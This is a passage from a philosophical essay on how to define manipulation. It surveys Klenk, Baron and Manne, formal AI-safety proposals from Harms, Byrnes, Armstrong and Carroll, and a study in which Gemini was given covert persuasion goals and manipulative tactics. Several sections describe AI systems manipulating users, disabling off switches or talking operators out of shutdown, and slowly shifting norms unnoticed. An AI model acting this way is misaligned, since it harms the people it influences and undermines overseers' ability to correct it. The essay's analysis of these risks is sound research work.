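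Gorin calls some acts manipulation without condemning them. In one of his examples, a doctor uses a framing effect to help a severely depressed patient make a decision that fits the patient's own considered judgement. He says the doctor manipulates her patient, but that this isn't even pro tanto wrong.

### Klenk's careless influencer

Klenk turns this idea into a definition with two conditions. An influencer aims to manipulate a target if and only if:

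1. she aims to get the target to do, think or feel something by some method;
2. she disregards whether the method reveals to the target any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The first condition excludes accidents. A man whose bad mood spreads through the office isn't manipulating his colleagues unless he is trying to affect them. The second condition concerns the method, not the result. A car salesman may sincerely believe that a customer has good reason to buy the car, but he still manipulates her if he doesn't care whether his pitch helps her see that reason. Parents of small children and officials who design nudges often care a good deal about what the target has reason to do, but by this definition they may still be manipulating, because they choose a method that works and don't care whether it shows the target those reasons.

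In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk explains that a method reveals reasons if it makes the target more likely to act on them because she recognises them. A picture or a display of emotion can do this, just as an argument can. Officials who put pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets to make the danger clear are therefore not manipulating smokers. Klenk compares the manipulator to a bullshitter in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, someone who doesn't care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who wants people to believe something false.

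Both conditions concern only the influencer, so it makes no difference whether the target notices the influence. Klenk thinks this is an advantage. If manipulation had to be hidden, a salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride would manipulate him only if the buyer didn't notice, and a lucky guess by the buyer would mean he had not been manipulated. But whether someone has persuaded or poisoned another person also depends partly on what happens to that person, which weakens this argument.

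His examples of open manipulation are better evidence. Besides Janice's father and the employee who drinks in front of his colleague, he describes Zaire, an expert in online marketing who is about to turn 30. She sees more and more advertisements for baby products and knows exactly how and why they reach her. She had no plans to have children but begins to have doubts. In another example, from Krstić and Saville, Japanese propagandists in the Second World War promise to treat Black American soldiers well if they defect. The Black soldiers know that the promise is false, and the propagandists know that they know. But white soldiers can't be sure that the Black soldiers know, so trust breaks down and the army withdraws the Black units, even though the promise deceived none of the Black soldiers.

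Unlike Noggle's definition, Klenk's also counts Werner's school principal as a manipulator, because he doesn't care whether his student sees any reason to obey.

Klenk suggests testing whether an influencer is careless by asking whether she would have chosen the method even if it had not revealed the target's reasons. For example, a meditation app's reminders are manipulative if the designers would have sent them anyway to keep people using the app.

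This test works for the app but not for James. If his arguments had given Jacques no reason to doubt God's existence, Jacques would have ignored them and James would have tried something else, so by Klenk's test James does care about revealing reasons. A better test is whether James would still have used the arguments if they had worked just as well without giving Jacques any reason, and he surely would have. This fits Klenk's own remark that a manipulator never aims to reveal reasons "as a final end". The better test still depends on James's psychology, and AI researchers have tried to state tests of intention formally.

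*Interpersonal Manipulation* adds a condition that influence counts as manipulation if its method does not actually reveal reasons. This seems to be a mistake, because a sincere teacher whose explanation was hopelessly muddled would then be manipulating her class.

Klenk also has to answer his own argument that manipulation can't be distinguished from coercion if it isn't hidden. He accepts that coercion may be one form of manipulation, distinguished by force and a loss of agency. This removes the difficulty, but it gives up the usual view that manipulation and coercion are separate.

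### Recklessness, excess and Joan's gifts

Marcia Baron also thinks that manipulators need not intend to lead anyone astray. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as saying that "a combination of intent and recklessness" is enough. The intent is to get the other person to do what one wants, and the recklessness is in how one goes about it. Baron adds that manipulators may be unaware of having this intent.

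Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks pay her too little attention. The presents make them feel guilty. Joan doesn't consciously intend this, but Manne thinks Joan is manipulating them. Manne also suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to.

Denying that Joan manipulates anyone would make it hard to say that small children do, or people who manipulate out of habit. If we accept the example, the definition depends on an aim that Joan would sincerely deny having. There can still be evidence for it. If her presents become modest whenever her relatives visit more often, that suggests the presents were meant to get them to visit. But one relative may see the presents as generous and another may see them as a reproach, and their opinions of Joan are likely to affect which they see. So although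 Joan's aim is a matter of fact, people who disagree about her may find it hard to establish.

An earlier paper, Baron's *Manipulativeness* (2003), treats manipulativeness as a vice in Aristotle's sense, one of two extremes with a virtue between them. This virtue concerns how far, when, by what means and for what ends to try to influence other people. Someone who lets a drunken guest drive home without trying to stop him is at one extreme, and the manipulative person, who tries to influence people too much or in the wrong way, is at the other.

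Baron's account explains what a nag and a liar have in common. However, the encyclopedia objects that the same excess appears in coercion, and in someone who keeps offering rational arguments after being asked to stop. The account is also openly evaluative. We can measure how often Joan tries to influence her relatives, but we can't say she does it too often without a view about how often she should.

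### Two meanings of "careless"

"Careless" can mean not caring about something, or taking less care than one should. A man who throws away an old newspaper without looking at it is careless in the first sense, and a nurse who doesn't read the label on a bottle is careless in the second. "Reckless" has the same ambiguity. In criminal law it usually means consciously taking an unjustified risk.

Klenk uses both senses. In *(Online) Manipulation* he says his definition identifies manipulation in a "non-moralised fashion" and leaves the question of which influence is appropriate for later. In *Interpersonal Manipulation* he writes that manipulators violate a norm of care between people. The two senses give the following results for the five test cases and for a salesman who is honest but indifferent to his customers' reasons.

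| Case | The influencer doesn't aim to reveal reasons | The influencer takes less care than is due |
|---|---|---|
| Iago and Othello | Yes | Yes |
| The obvious guilt trip | Yes, if the daughter only wants the guilt to work | Depends on what she and her father owe each other |
| The surgeon | Yes, if she chose the figure for its pull | Yes, if surgeons owe patients a balanced picture |
| Dressing up for an interview | Yes, if the candidate only wants to make an impression | No, unless candidates owe interviewers more than honesty |
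| The friend with a fact | No, if she wants the woman to be able to judge | No |
| The honest but indifferent salesman | Yes | No, if sellers owe customers only honesty |

The salesman never lies. He tells customers how little fuel the car uses because that sells cars, and he would play them a cheerful tune instead if that sold more. In the first sense of "careless", he manipulates them even when he reads out the figures. A colleague who reads out the same figures so that customers can judge for themselves does not manipulate them. Customers would hear and learn the same things from both men.

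The first sense makes the definition nearly value-free. An observer has to find out what the salesman was trying to do, but doesn't have to decide what reasons there are for buying a car. But it also makes the definition very broad. Someone who shouts "Look out!" at a stranger stepping in front of a bus wants him to jump back, and may not care whether he first sees why. By this definition, she is manipulating him. Klenk accepts that a great many sales will count as manipulation, and replies that manipulation need not be wrong. Defenders of the loose definition by mechanism gave the same answer and, like him, they still had to say which manipulation is objectionable.

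In the second sense, the woman who shouts isn't manipulating, because nobody owes a stranger an explanation in an emergency. The salesman isn't manipulating either, on the usual view of what sellers owe their customers. But if he becomes a paid financial adviser and recommends investments with the same honesty and indifference, many people would say he owes his clients more. His state of mind is the same in both jobs, so the different verdict must come from a judgement about his duties. Klenk's proposal then becomes a moralized definition, at least where the care in question is something people owe one another.

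We could try to avoid this by comparing an influencer's behaviour with what people in the same position usually do, which is a matter of fact. But then a salesman who flatters his customers would not be manipulating them if everyone in his trade did the same. Predictive baselines had the same problem.

Klenk seems to want the wider definition, since he thinks lovers and parents often manipulate one another properly. But he also says that a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a medicine can avoid manipulating readers without caring about their ends. In the first sense of "careless", that is true only if the marketer chose the poster because it informs people. If he would have been just as happy with a picture of a smiling actor, he is in the same position as the salesman.

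### Influencers without minds

If manipulation requires an aim, it isn't clear that a machine can manipulate anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests versions of a website and keeps those that make people buy more or stay longer. The algorithm may end up using tactics that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One answer is that the designers are responsible because they did not take sufficient care to prevent this, but deciding what is sufficient again requires a view about how much care they owed.

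In *Manipulative Machines*, Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2022) tentatively favour changing the concept of manipulation to make better sense of what machines do. They explain in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* that simply dropping the requirement of intention would count too many cases as manipulation. In their example, someone gives a man, Daniel, a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the excitement of a former relationship. This affects his desires directly and bypasses his decision-making, but they don't think the person has manipulated him.

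It is odd to say that a program disregards reasons if it can't take them into account. In 2021 Klenk doubted that most artificial intelligence could aim to reveal reasons at all, because it couldn't grasp what a reason was. Defining manipulation by carelessness might still seem to suit machines better than defining it by aim, since a program can lack concern for reasons without malice.

Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, defines manipulated behaviour as behaviour explained by an injustice, whatever the source of the influence. On this view, Othello's belief about his wife would still be manipulated if Iago had been a robot, but only false if it had come from a bad dream. We can apply this definition without knowing whether a machine has intentions, but we have to decide what counts as an injustice.

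## Formal definitions: comparing, predicting and optimizing a person's choice

A machine can learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways this could happen. Engineers train recommender systems, the programs that choose what a website shows each visitor, to maximize things like watch time. A recommender can increase watch time by drawing people into a long series of videos that they keep watching only because they have already spent so many hours on it. Engineers also train chatbots to win the approval of human raters, and an authoritative tone may win approval even when the answer is wrong. A chatbot that learns by imitating text from the internet will also imitate some manipulative text.

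An engineer who wants to keep a system from learning to manipulate people has to specify what training should penalize. People can work with a vague definition of manipulation because they fill the gaps with common sense. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so if the definition misses some kind of manipulation, the system may learn that kind. A value-free definition would be especially useful because engineers could apply it without first solving the much harder problem of specifying what is good for people.

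Researchers in AI safety also want people to be able to correct a system or switch it off. A system that can reach its goal only if it keeps running might disable the off switch or talk its operators out of using it. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, notes that both would defeat the purpose of the switch. But a system that never changed its operators' minds couldn't warn them about a mistake. Byrnes calls acceptable influence "counsel" and surveys attempts to define how it differs from manipulation.

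### Comparing the choice with silence

The simplest proposal compares what a person chooses with what she would have chosen if the system had done nothing. For a customer deciding whether to refuse a product, the measure is:

influence = P(refuse, given the message) − P(refuse, given silence)

Suppose the message raises the probability that she refuses from 0.2 to 0.8. The influence is 0.6 whether the message is a true safety recall, which tells her something she needed to know, or a selection of the nine worst reviews of a product that nine hundred people liked, which misleads her.

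In 2024, Max Harms proposed a comparison of this kind, which penalizes the system for any difference between the person's values and what they would have been if the system had done nothing. Byrnes reports that Harms offered it as a stopgap because he didn't know how to separate counsel from manipulation. Harms admitted that it would discourage the system even from talking about the history of philosophy.

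Byrnes objected that plain facts also change what people want. Harms replied that he was concerned with ultimate values, not plans. If a system tells him that a shop is closed, he will drop his plan to go there, but his ultimate values won't change, so the system incurs no penalty.

This reply works for the recall, since the customer wanted a safe product all along. But it applies equally to the misleading reviews, which don't change her ultimate values either. Iago would also escape the penalty for much of the play, because he first changes Othello's belief about his wife. Harms's distinction may identify one serious kind of manipulation, but it needs a separate rule against misleading people.

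Requiring the system to tell the truth isn't enough. Suppose an investor thinks fund A will return 5% and fund B 6%, when the true figures are 2% and 3%. She is too optimistic about both but has rightly chosen B. An adviser who earns a commission on A shows her accurate records for B and says nothing about A. She now thinks B will return 3% and A 5%, so she switches to A and loses a percentage point a year. Everything the adviser showed her was true, and her beliefs are more accurate than before. To object, we have to say that he should also have shown her the records for A, which relies on a standard of relevance like the one in Noggle's definition.

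Harms himself worries about a system that warps his ultimate values by telling him one fact after another. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that even truthful AI systems that coerce nobody can wear down people's control over their lives. In their simulations, an AI adviser could change people's goals drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them. The simulated people updated their goals by simple rules, so the results are weak evidence about real people. The paper suggests a fixed limit on how far AI systems may influence values, but such a limit would treat an inspiring teacher and a cult recruiter alike if they changed someone's values by the same amount.

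Silence is also a strange baseline because the system's own silence then always counts as zero influence. Suppose the system knows about the recall but keeps quiet because its owner profits from sales. The probability that the customer refuses stays at 0.2, so the measured influence is zero. Yet most people would blame a human salesman who did this, and many would call him manipulative. We could instead compare the system's silence with what an honest assistant would have said, but then we need a view about what an assistant owes a customer. Correcting Nozick's predictive baseline required a similar view about what people owe each other.

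For many systems, it isn't clear what doing nothing would be. Carroll and colleagues describe attempts to estimate how people's preferences would have shifted without a recommender system, so that engineers can penalize only the rest of the change. Suppose a user now has a 50% chance of supporting some policy. After a year with this system, the chance will be 65%. It would have been 55% with no social media at all, 60% with a feed that showed the newest posts first, and 70% with a competitor's feed. Depending on which alternative is the baseline, the system has raised the chance by ten points, raised it by five, or lowered it by five. Using his present 50% as the baseline gives a rise of fifteen points, but this attributes to the system the effect of everything he would have learned in a year anyway. Carroll and colleagues add that people might become more polarized without the system, in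 which case its designers would be protecting a change that many of those people would regret.

### Comparing the choice with ideal reflection

Byrnes considers another baseline, which is what the person would conclude on her own, given unlimited time and good circumstances. By this standard, a system counsels her if it moves her towards that conclusion and manipulates her if it moves her away from it.

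This separates the two messages. Suppose the customer would certainly refuse the recalled product on full reflection. The recall raises her probability of refusing from 0.2 to 0.8, so the gap between her actual and ideal probabilities falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Now suppose the product with the bad reviews is in fact good, and on full reflection she would refuse it with a probability of only 0.1. The reviews also raise her probability of refusing from 0.2 to 0.8, but the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.7.

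However, the measure does not depend on the method of influence. If the system had made up a story about a burned child to get the customer to take the real recall seriously, the gap would have closed by just as much. The nurse who flirts with a heart patient until he takes his medicine also closes a gap. A defender could also ask whether the customer would, on reflection, approve of being lied to for her own safety. That seems a better test, but it makes the prediction harder, because the system must also work out her considered opinion of every technique it might use.

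Somebody still has to define ideal reflection. Byrnes asks whether a person with infinite time would go mad, how many people would end up with true beliefs, and whether we would like the results. Take Daniel, whose friend Ruth frightened him back to church with descriptions of hell. After a year of reflection among Ruth's congregation, he may conclude that he was right to be afraid, but after a year among sceptics he may conclude that Ruth exploited his fear. Requiring accurate information and freedom from pressure doesn't help much, since the believers and the sceptics disagree about which information is accurate, and each group may regard the other's company as pressure.

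If the designers define good circumstances, they use their own standards of good thinking. They could let Daniel define them, but Ruth may already have changed his standards. Byrnes notes that a brainwashed person is by definition very happy with the result, so he thinks the judgement should come before the influence. This works for sudden brainwashing but less well for ordinary education, which people often resent at the time and approve of later.

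Carroll and colleagues discuss the more modest idea of asking people. A social network could ask its users how much time they want to spend on it next month and take the answers into account. It could also ask them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Anyone can check the answers to survey questions like these. But companies have a financial interest in ignoring some of the answers, and it might be wrong to honour others. If a man asked for a feed that would make him hate his neighbours more, most people wouldn't want the company to oblige him.

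Byrnes also objects that he has no idea how to train a system to care about something as abstract as a person's idealized conclusions. He asks whether such a system, if he could train one, would accept correction from the person as she is now, since it might expect her to change her mind on reflection.

### Ignoring the effect on the decision

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when satellites reported five nuclear missiles heading for the Soviet Union. Petrov disobeyed orders and didn't pass the warning on. Armstrong imagines that an AI system served Petrov's breakfast that morning, and that what he ate influenced his decision. Serving eggs isn't manipulation if the system doesn't know how they will affect Petrov, and Armstrong thinks that knowing the effect doesn't by itself make it manipulation either.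 In his view, manipulation starts when the system serves eggs because of what they will make Petrov decide.

He concludes that a system should know how its actions affect people's decisions but shouldn't take this into account when choosing what to do. We can write this condition down. Let U be the value the system assigns to an action together with the person's decision. An ordinary system chooses the action with the highest expected value:

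sum over decisions of P(decision, given the action) × U(action, decision)

An indifferent system replaces the probability of the person's choice with a fixed one that is the same for every action. Suppose a shopping site's system gets 10 points for a sale. The probability that a customer buys is 0.3 with a plain description and 0.5 with a ticking countdown clock. An ordinary system's expected score is 3 points with the description and 5 with the clock, so it shows the clock. The indifferent system uses 0.3 for both, so its expected score is 3 points either way, and even a small reward for clarity will make it choose the plain description.

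Engineers can get a similar result by designing a system to plan with a deliberately false model of the world, in which its outputs don't affect certain parts of the user's mind, such as moods or beliefs. Carroll and colleagues cite a proposal in which designers list these parts as a "delicate state". The designers then have to decide which parts of a person a machine may properly influence.

Armstrong's condition is about the influencer's aim, so it has some of the strengths of Gorin's and Klenk's accounts. Under this condition, James is manipulative even if every argument he used was sound, because he chose his arguments for their effect on his cousin. Byrnes says the condition matches ordinary intuitions pretty well. He rejects it anyway, because he thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover surprising truths and explain them to people. A system that chose its words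 without regard to what its listeners ended up believing would explain things badly. Byrnes wants something more like an argumentative expert who notices where people are confused and keeps looking for a better way to put it, which requires choosing words for their effect.

One could reply that a teacher should care about what people understand but not what they decide. The friend who knows about the demolition can make sure the woman understands it and let her decide about the lease. This rule is sensible for friends but harder to apply to a system that can predict what people will do with each thing they learn. Byrnes points out that beliefs and desires are entangled, and when the system chooses which misunderstanding to clear up first, it may in effect be choosing what the person decides.

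Armstrong himself raised a related difficulty. A well-meaning expert explaining something complicated will simplify, leave things out and emphasize what helps the listener follow. A clever manipulator does the same, and can mislead people just by choosing the order of true facts. Armstrong thought the only difference was whether the listener ended up understanding the situation better. But engineers who reward a system for improving a listener's understanding are rewarding it for producing a particular state of mind.

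A critic answered that teachers measure understanding routinely, and well enough. Armstrong replied that some religious groups regard secular education as indoctrination, so whoever decides whether teaching has improved a pupil's understanding is using some of their own values. The critic has a point about narrow questions, since an examiner can find out whether a pupil can solve an equation without holding any view about religion. But when people disagree about what there is to understand, the examiner has to take a side. A reply to Byrnes makes a similar point with a conspiracy theorist who is as sincere, patient and eager for people to understand as the argumentative expert.

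Another suggestion is to check whether the outcome depends on what the person wanted, but facts often override preferences just as manipulation does. If a customer asks an assistant for help with buying shoes, and ends up with blue ones whether she came in wanting blue, black or brown, the test implies that the assistant has probably manipulated her. An experimenter could check this using customers with different preferences. But they may all have bought blue shoes because the assistant told them, truthfully, that the shop had no others. A safety recall should likewise lead nearly everyone to refuse the product, whatever their tastes.

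### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues don't propose a single definition. They describe four features that a definition might include, and find a difficulty with each.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from the system's choices to the things they affect, and from there to its reward. If a path from choice to reward runs through the user's state of mind, the system has an incentive to change that state. For example, the posts a recommender shows today affect the user's mood, which affects how much he clicks tomorrow. Finding such a path requires no moral judgement, although researchers may disagree about which diagram fits a real system. But a system with an incentive may never learn to act on it, and a system that imitates manipulative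 text may manipulate people without an incentive.

*Intent* is meant to separate systematic influence from accidents. Carroll and colleagues summarize a definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, on which an agent intends an action, roughly, if:

1. it performed the action;
2. it could have done something else;
3. by its own model of the world and its own values, no alternative had a higher expected value.

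Hal Ashton draws on criminal law to define when a system intends a result. The system must have had alternatives, be able to observe the result, foresee that its action will cause it, and benefit from it.

These conditions are hard to test on a language model because nobody can directly observe what it expects or values. A definition of agency by Kenton and colleagues suggests an indirect test. They count a system as an agent if it would change its behaviour when its actions had different effects. If countdown clocks stopped increasing sales and the shopping system dropped them, that would be good evidence that it had been using them to increase sales. The evidence about what Joan wanted from her presents was of the same kind.

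Formal definitions of deception also rely on intent. Most writers agree that deceiving someone means intending to cause a belief that one thinks is false. That definition uses no value words, and it covers Iago. A reader who replied to Byrnes thinks much of manipulation can be defined similarly, as one party causing false beliefs that lead another to act for the first party's ends. This seems right for deception, which is probably the formal approach's greatest success. But Carroll and colleagues treat deception as only one kind of manipulation. The father whose daughter makes him feel guilty, for example, may believe nothing false.

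Intent alone doesn't separate manipulation from counsel either. The friend who mentions the demolition could have said nothing, and she spoke because she thought it best. She therefore meets Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's conditions for intent, just as Iago does.

*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers can ask them, but people may be wrong about how the system works, and some will agree that it changed them just because someone asked. Even the designers often don't understand what their system has learned. Carroll and colleagues also find it unclear whether people must be unaware of how the system chooses, how its makers trained it, or that it exists. They still think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, for the same reason as Susser and colleagues, so obvious guilt trips are a problem for their account too.

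*Harm* is the term that most openly involves a value judgement. On one definition, an action harms someone if and only if she would have been better off overall without it. To apply this definition, we need a baseline and a view about what makes her better off. Carroll and colleagues say that deciding which realistic changes in people's beliefs and preferences are harmful will be "politically fraught".

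Without harm, the definition would cover some influence that hardly anyone would call manipulative. Carroll and colleagues describe a program that chooses the order of maths exercises so that students learn faster, an example they use against the view that all intentional influence is manipulation. The program has an incentive to change what students believe, because its makers reward it for doing so. If it plans ahead, it also has intent, and if the students don't know how it picks the next exercise, its influence is covert. It then has three of the four features. Requiring harm would exclude the program, because learning maths is good for people. Requiring a lack of consent might exclude it too, if the students asked for help with maths. Whether they agreed is a fact, but Carroll and colleagues ask for *meaningful* consent, and a company that hides its agreement on page 40 of the terms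 of service may disagree with others about what counts as meaningful.

### An experiment with 10,101 people

Researchers who want to measure manipulation have to work with an imperfect definition. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which developed the model. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They hold that manipulation in this sense always does some harm, whether or not its results are harmful, because it doesn't respect the target's ability to deliberate.

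The nine studies covered public policy, finance and health. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported a policy or which of two invented food supplements they preferred. About a third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the topic with the model for at least five exchanges. The researchers gave the model a covert goal in all of these conversations. For one group, they told it to use particular manipulative tactics, and for the other, they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Everyone then gave their opinion again and had the chance to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

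The researchers counted how often the model used any of eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one tactic when it had instructions to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had only the covert goal.

Using more tactics didn't reliably increase influence. On three of the four policy measures, people who talked to either version of the model were more likely to change than people who read the cards. The two versions didn't differ significantly on policy. In finance, the version told to manipulate did better on one measure. In health, the version with only a covert goal was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's opinions. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in the direction the model was arguing for, but this may be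 because the model used more of them on people who were resisting it.

The percentages are factual, but getting them took several judgements. The researchers chose the eight tactics from a longer list after asking outside experts which mattered most for people's ability to deliberate. They used another language model to find the tactics in the conversations, and checked its results against 5,401 human annotations. Two annotators can agree on whether a deadline was false by looking it up, but to judge an appeal to fear they need a view about how much fear the policy deserves, as with the lung pictures.

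The 8.8% figure depends on defining manipulation by the tactics used. If manipulation is defined by hidden intention instead, the model was arguably manipulating people in the other 91.2% of its responses too, since it was pursuing a goal it had been told to conceal. Both 8.8% and 100% can be right, because they rest on different definitions.

The influence results use the cards as a baseline. The cards were one-sided, so the study compares a biased conversation with biased reading, and doesn't measure how far either moved people from what they would have thought with balanced information. The health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive, and the researchers think this may partly explain why the model seemed weak on health. They also call their measure *persuasive* efficacy, because a participant may have changed her mind in response to a good argument.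 The measure has the same limitation as the influence of 0.6 in the recall example.

According to Akbulut and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". The researchers couldn't ethically have tested for significant harm, because they would have had to cause it.

### Using judgement instead of a formula

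Byrnes considers several other formal proposals. One is to penalize a system for having large effects on the world, because changing someone's goals usually has large effects. But learning a true and important fact can also have large effects. Another proposal is that we recognize an agent when we can predict what it will achieve but not how. By that definition, someone whom a machine had brainwashed into wanting paperclips would still be an agent if he were clever about getting them. Game theory can explain why people hold one another responsible, but it usually takes their goals as given, and manipulation may change those goals.

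Byrnes currently guesses that manipulation has no precise definition that would be useful for making AI safe. He attributes this to mistaken intuitions about free will, but his objections to the individual proposals don't depend on that diagnosis. The objections show that these proposals fail, but not that every proposal must. Byrnes wants a definition that will still hold when a system more intelligent than its makers is searching for ways around it. Someone who only needs to detect lies, or to stop a shopping site from showing false countdowns, can manage with much less.

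As an alternative, he considers having systems learn people's overall sense of which interactions are good and bad, and act accordingly. This replaces a formula with human judgement. Companies that publish rules for their chatbots already do something like it. In the summary of its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic asks them to act according to good values and to avoid actions that are "inappropriate, dangerous, or harmful". Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* lists being non-manipulative as a part of honesty, separate from being truthful and being non-deceptive. Under this list, showing that a model deceived nobody isn't enough to show that it didn't manipulate anyone. The model also has to judge what is inappropriate, and the summary gives no procedure for that.

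One reader replied to Byrnes that drawing the line takes a judgement call, that people can make it, and that the results would probably be decent, if not perfect. Byrnes worries that a system with its own goal could follow the norms of the day while gradually shifting them in its favour, and that the people judging it would see nothing wrong at any step. He thinks people who are good at influencing others already do something similar when they call what they do inspiration or leadership.

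## The view that a moral judgement is part of the meaning

Neutral definitions may fail because people use "manipulation" for influence they object to and kinder words for much the same influence when they approve of it, as when manipulators call what they do leadership. If the objection is part of the meaning of "manipulation", a definition that leaves it out does not define manipulation.

### The evidence from usage

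Calling an act manipulative is ordinarily a criticism. Someone who hears "you manipulated me" will usually deny it, apologize or make an excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation grants that a morally neutral definition misses part of what people typically mean, because they use the word partly to express disapproval of an influence.

People also stop calling an influence manipulative when they come to approve of it. A man whose wife nags him into seeing a doctor may complain on the way there that she is manipulating him. If the doctor finds something serious, he may say instead that she persuaded him.

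Finally, no list of neutral features has matched how people use the word "manipulation". In 1996 Noggle wondered what, if anything, united his own examples, which included lies, temptation, insinuation and conditioning. The neutral definitions wide enough to cover both guilt trips and Iago's scheming also covered harmless acts, such as dressing for an interview or planning a surprise party. We should expect this if disapproval is what unites the cases we call manipulation.

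None of this is conclusive. "You broke my window" is also a complaint, although "break" is a neutral word. The husband may have changed his mind about whether his wife's warnings were reasonable, not just about whether he approves of them. Cases of manipulation must also have something in common besides our disapproval, since people disapprove of burglary without calling it manipulation.

Some speakers also use the word "manipulation" without criticizing anyone. The evolutionary psychologist David Buss and his colleagues use it more or less as a synonym for "influence". Greenspan observes that popular books often commend manipulation as a "people-management" skill, and she gives Tom Sawyer's trick with the fence as a possible example of benign manipulation. A defender of the moral reading could reply that the word has several meanings and only one of them is critical. Jongepier and Klenk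 think this reply may work for scientists who manipulate the subjects of an experiment, but they doubt that it works for praise of manipulation in ordinary life. In an example they take from Allen Wood, a politician skilfully manipulates a heckler into silence instead of having security guards drag him out, and we may well applaud the politician.

We might applaud a manipulator only for his cunning, or for avoiding something worse, and still think something was wrong with what he did. An artist who works on an audience's feelings is a harder example for this view, because it is difficult to find anything wrong with that.

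### The interrogator and the bomb

The standard counterexample to defining manipulation as wrongful influence other than coercion is the case of a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb. Suppose an interrogator flatters her and falsely tells her that her comrades have deserted her. She tells him where the bomb is, and the police reach it in time. Most people would say that he manipulated her and was right to do it.

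Under this definition, we have to give up one of those judgements. We could say that he acted wrongly, but this is about as hard to accept as Kant's view that one may not lie even to save a life. Or we could say that he didn't manipulate her. But suppose he used the same words on another prisoner to find out something trivial, which would have been wrong. He would then have manipulated the second prisoner but not the first, although he did the same thing to both. A psychologist watching him would have to know about the bomb to say whether she had seen manipulation.

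A defender can point out that "murder" works this way. Two people may fire the same kind of shot, but if one is defending himself, only the other commits murder. But we have the word "killing" for what the two acts have in common. We also want a word for what the interrogator did to both prisoners, and "manipulation" is the obvious one.

A weaker definition requires only that the influence be pro tanto wrong. The lives the interrogator saves can then justify his manipulation. Suppose he could have got the location just as quickly by telling her, truthfully, that her sister works in the building. If that would have been morally better, then something did count against the flattery and the lie. Some people will answer that it makes no difference how he treats a woman who is trying to kill hundreds of people. On the pro tanto definition, they can't consistently say that he manipulated her. Yet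 they seem to understand the word when they say that he did, and that there was nothing wrong with it.

Their opinion fits better with the idea that manipulation is only *presumptively* wrong, meaning that it is wrong unless something defeats the presumption, in which case nothing counts against the act. Misdirection in a football match and playing on an audience's emotions in a theatre are examples where the presumption is defeated. Marcia Baron combines the two ideas. In her view there is always a presumption against manipulation, and where nothing defeats it, the manipulation is pro tanto wrong, so other considerations can still outweigh it.

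The claim that manipulation is presumptively wrong is a plausible moral view, but it makes a poor definition. "Presumptively wrongful influence" would include bribes and threats, so the definition also has to say which kind of influence it means. If we add a neutral description of the right kind, we can use that description to identify manipulation without the presumption. If the description isn't neutral, we still have to explain what value judgement it contains. Shlomo Cohen also denies that manipulation is typically bad. He may be mistaken, but he doesn't seem to be contradicting himself, as he would be if he said that murder was typically fine. A critic could reply that Cohen uses the word too broadly.

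Suppose instead that the interrogator uses no flattery and no lies, but makes the terrorist feel guilty about the people she is about to kill. The encyclopedia entry suggests that this may not be manipulation. We approve of the interrogation in both versions, and for the same reason, but "manipulation" fits the lie about her comrades much better than it fits the guilt. So our approval can't explain why people withhold the word. They seem to withhold it because she *ought* to feel guilty. This favours a norm-based definition over a moralized one, although in this case the norm for guilt depends on a moral judgement about bombing.

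### Thick concepts and the outsider

The most sophisticated version of the view treats manipulation as a "thick concept" rather than defining it by a verdict. The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced that phrase in 1985 for concepts such as courage, treachery and brutality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Williams thought that the facts determine whether such a concept applies, and that when it does, this typically gives people a reason to act. "Wrong" and "good" are thin by comparison, because they evaluate something but barely describe it.

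If "manipulative" is thick, calling the interrogator manipulative both describes how he worked on his prisoner and counts against his methods. Jongepier and Klenk stress that whether the word is thick is largely independent of whether manipulation can be permissible. For example, a remark can be brutal and still be the right thing to say.

Most words that both describe and evaluate might seem easy to divide. "Manipulative" could mean "influencing people in such-and-such a way", where the description settles which acts are manipulative and the disapproval is only a tag attached to it. John McDowell argued against this picture in 1981, and Williams took up the argument. It asks us to imagine an outsider who doesn't share, or even understand, the sexual morality behind the word "chaste":

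1. If the description alone settled what "chaste" applies to, the outsider could learn to apply it to new cases without any grasp of the evaluation.
2. The outsider could not do this.
3. So the description alone doesn't settle what "chaste" applies to.

Someone who had never seen the point of objecting to how people influence one another would be an outsider to the concept of manipulation. We could tell her that Iago and the guilt-tripping daughter are manipulators, and that the candidate in the suit and the friend with news of the demolition are not. She still couldn't classify a nurse who tells a frightened boy how brave he is so that he will hold still for an injection. The nurse works on someone's feelings, as the daughter does, and means well, as the friend does, and the outsider can't tell which resemblance matters. On McDowell's view, we can ask whether the same thing is wrong with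 the nurse's tactic as with the daughter's only because we see what is objectionable about the daughter's.

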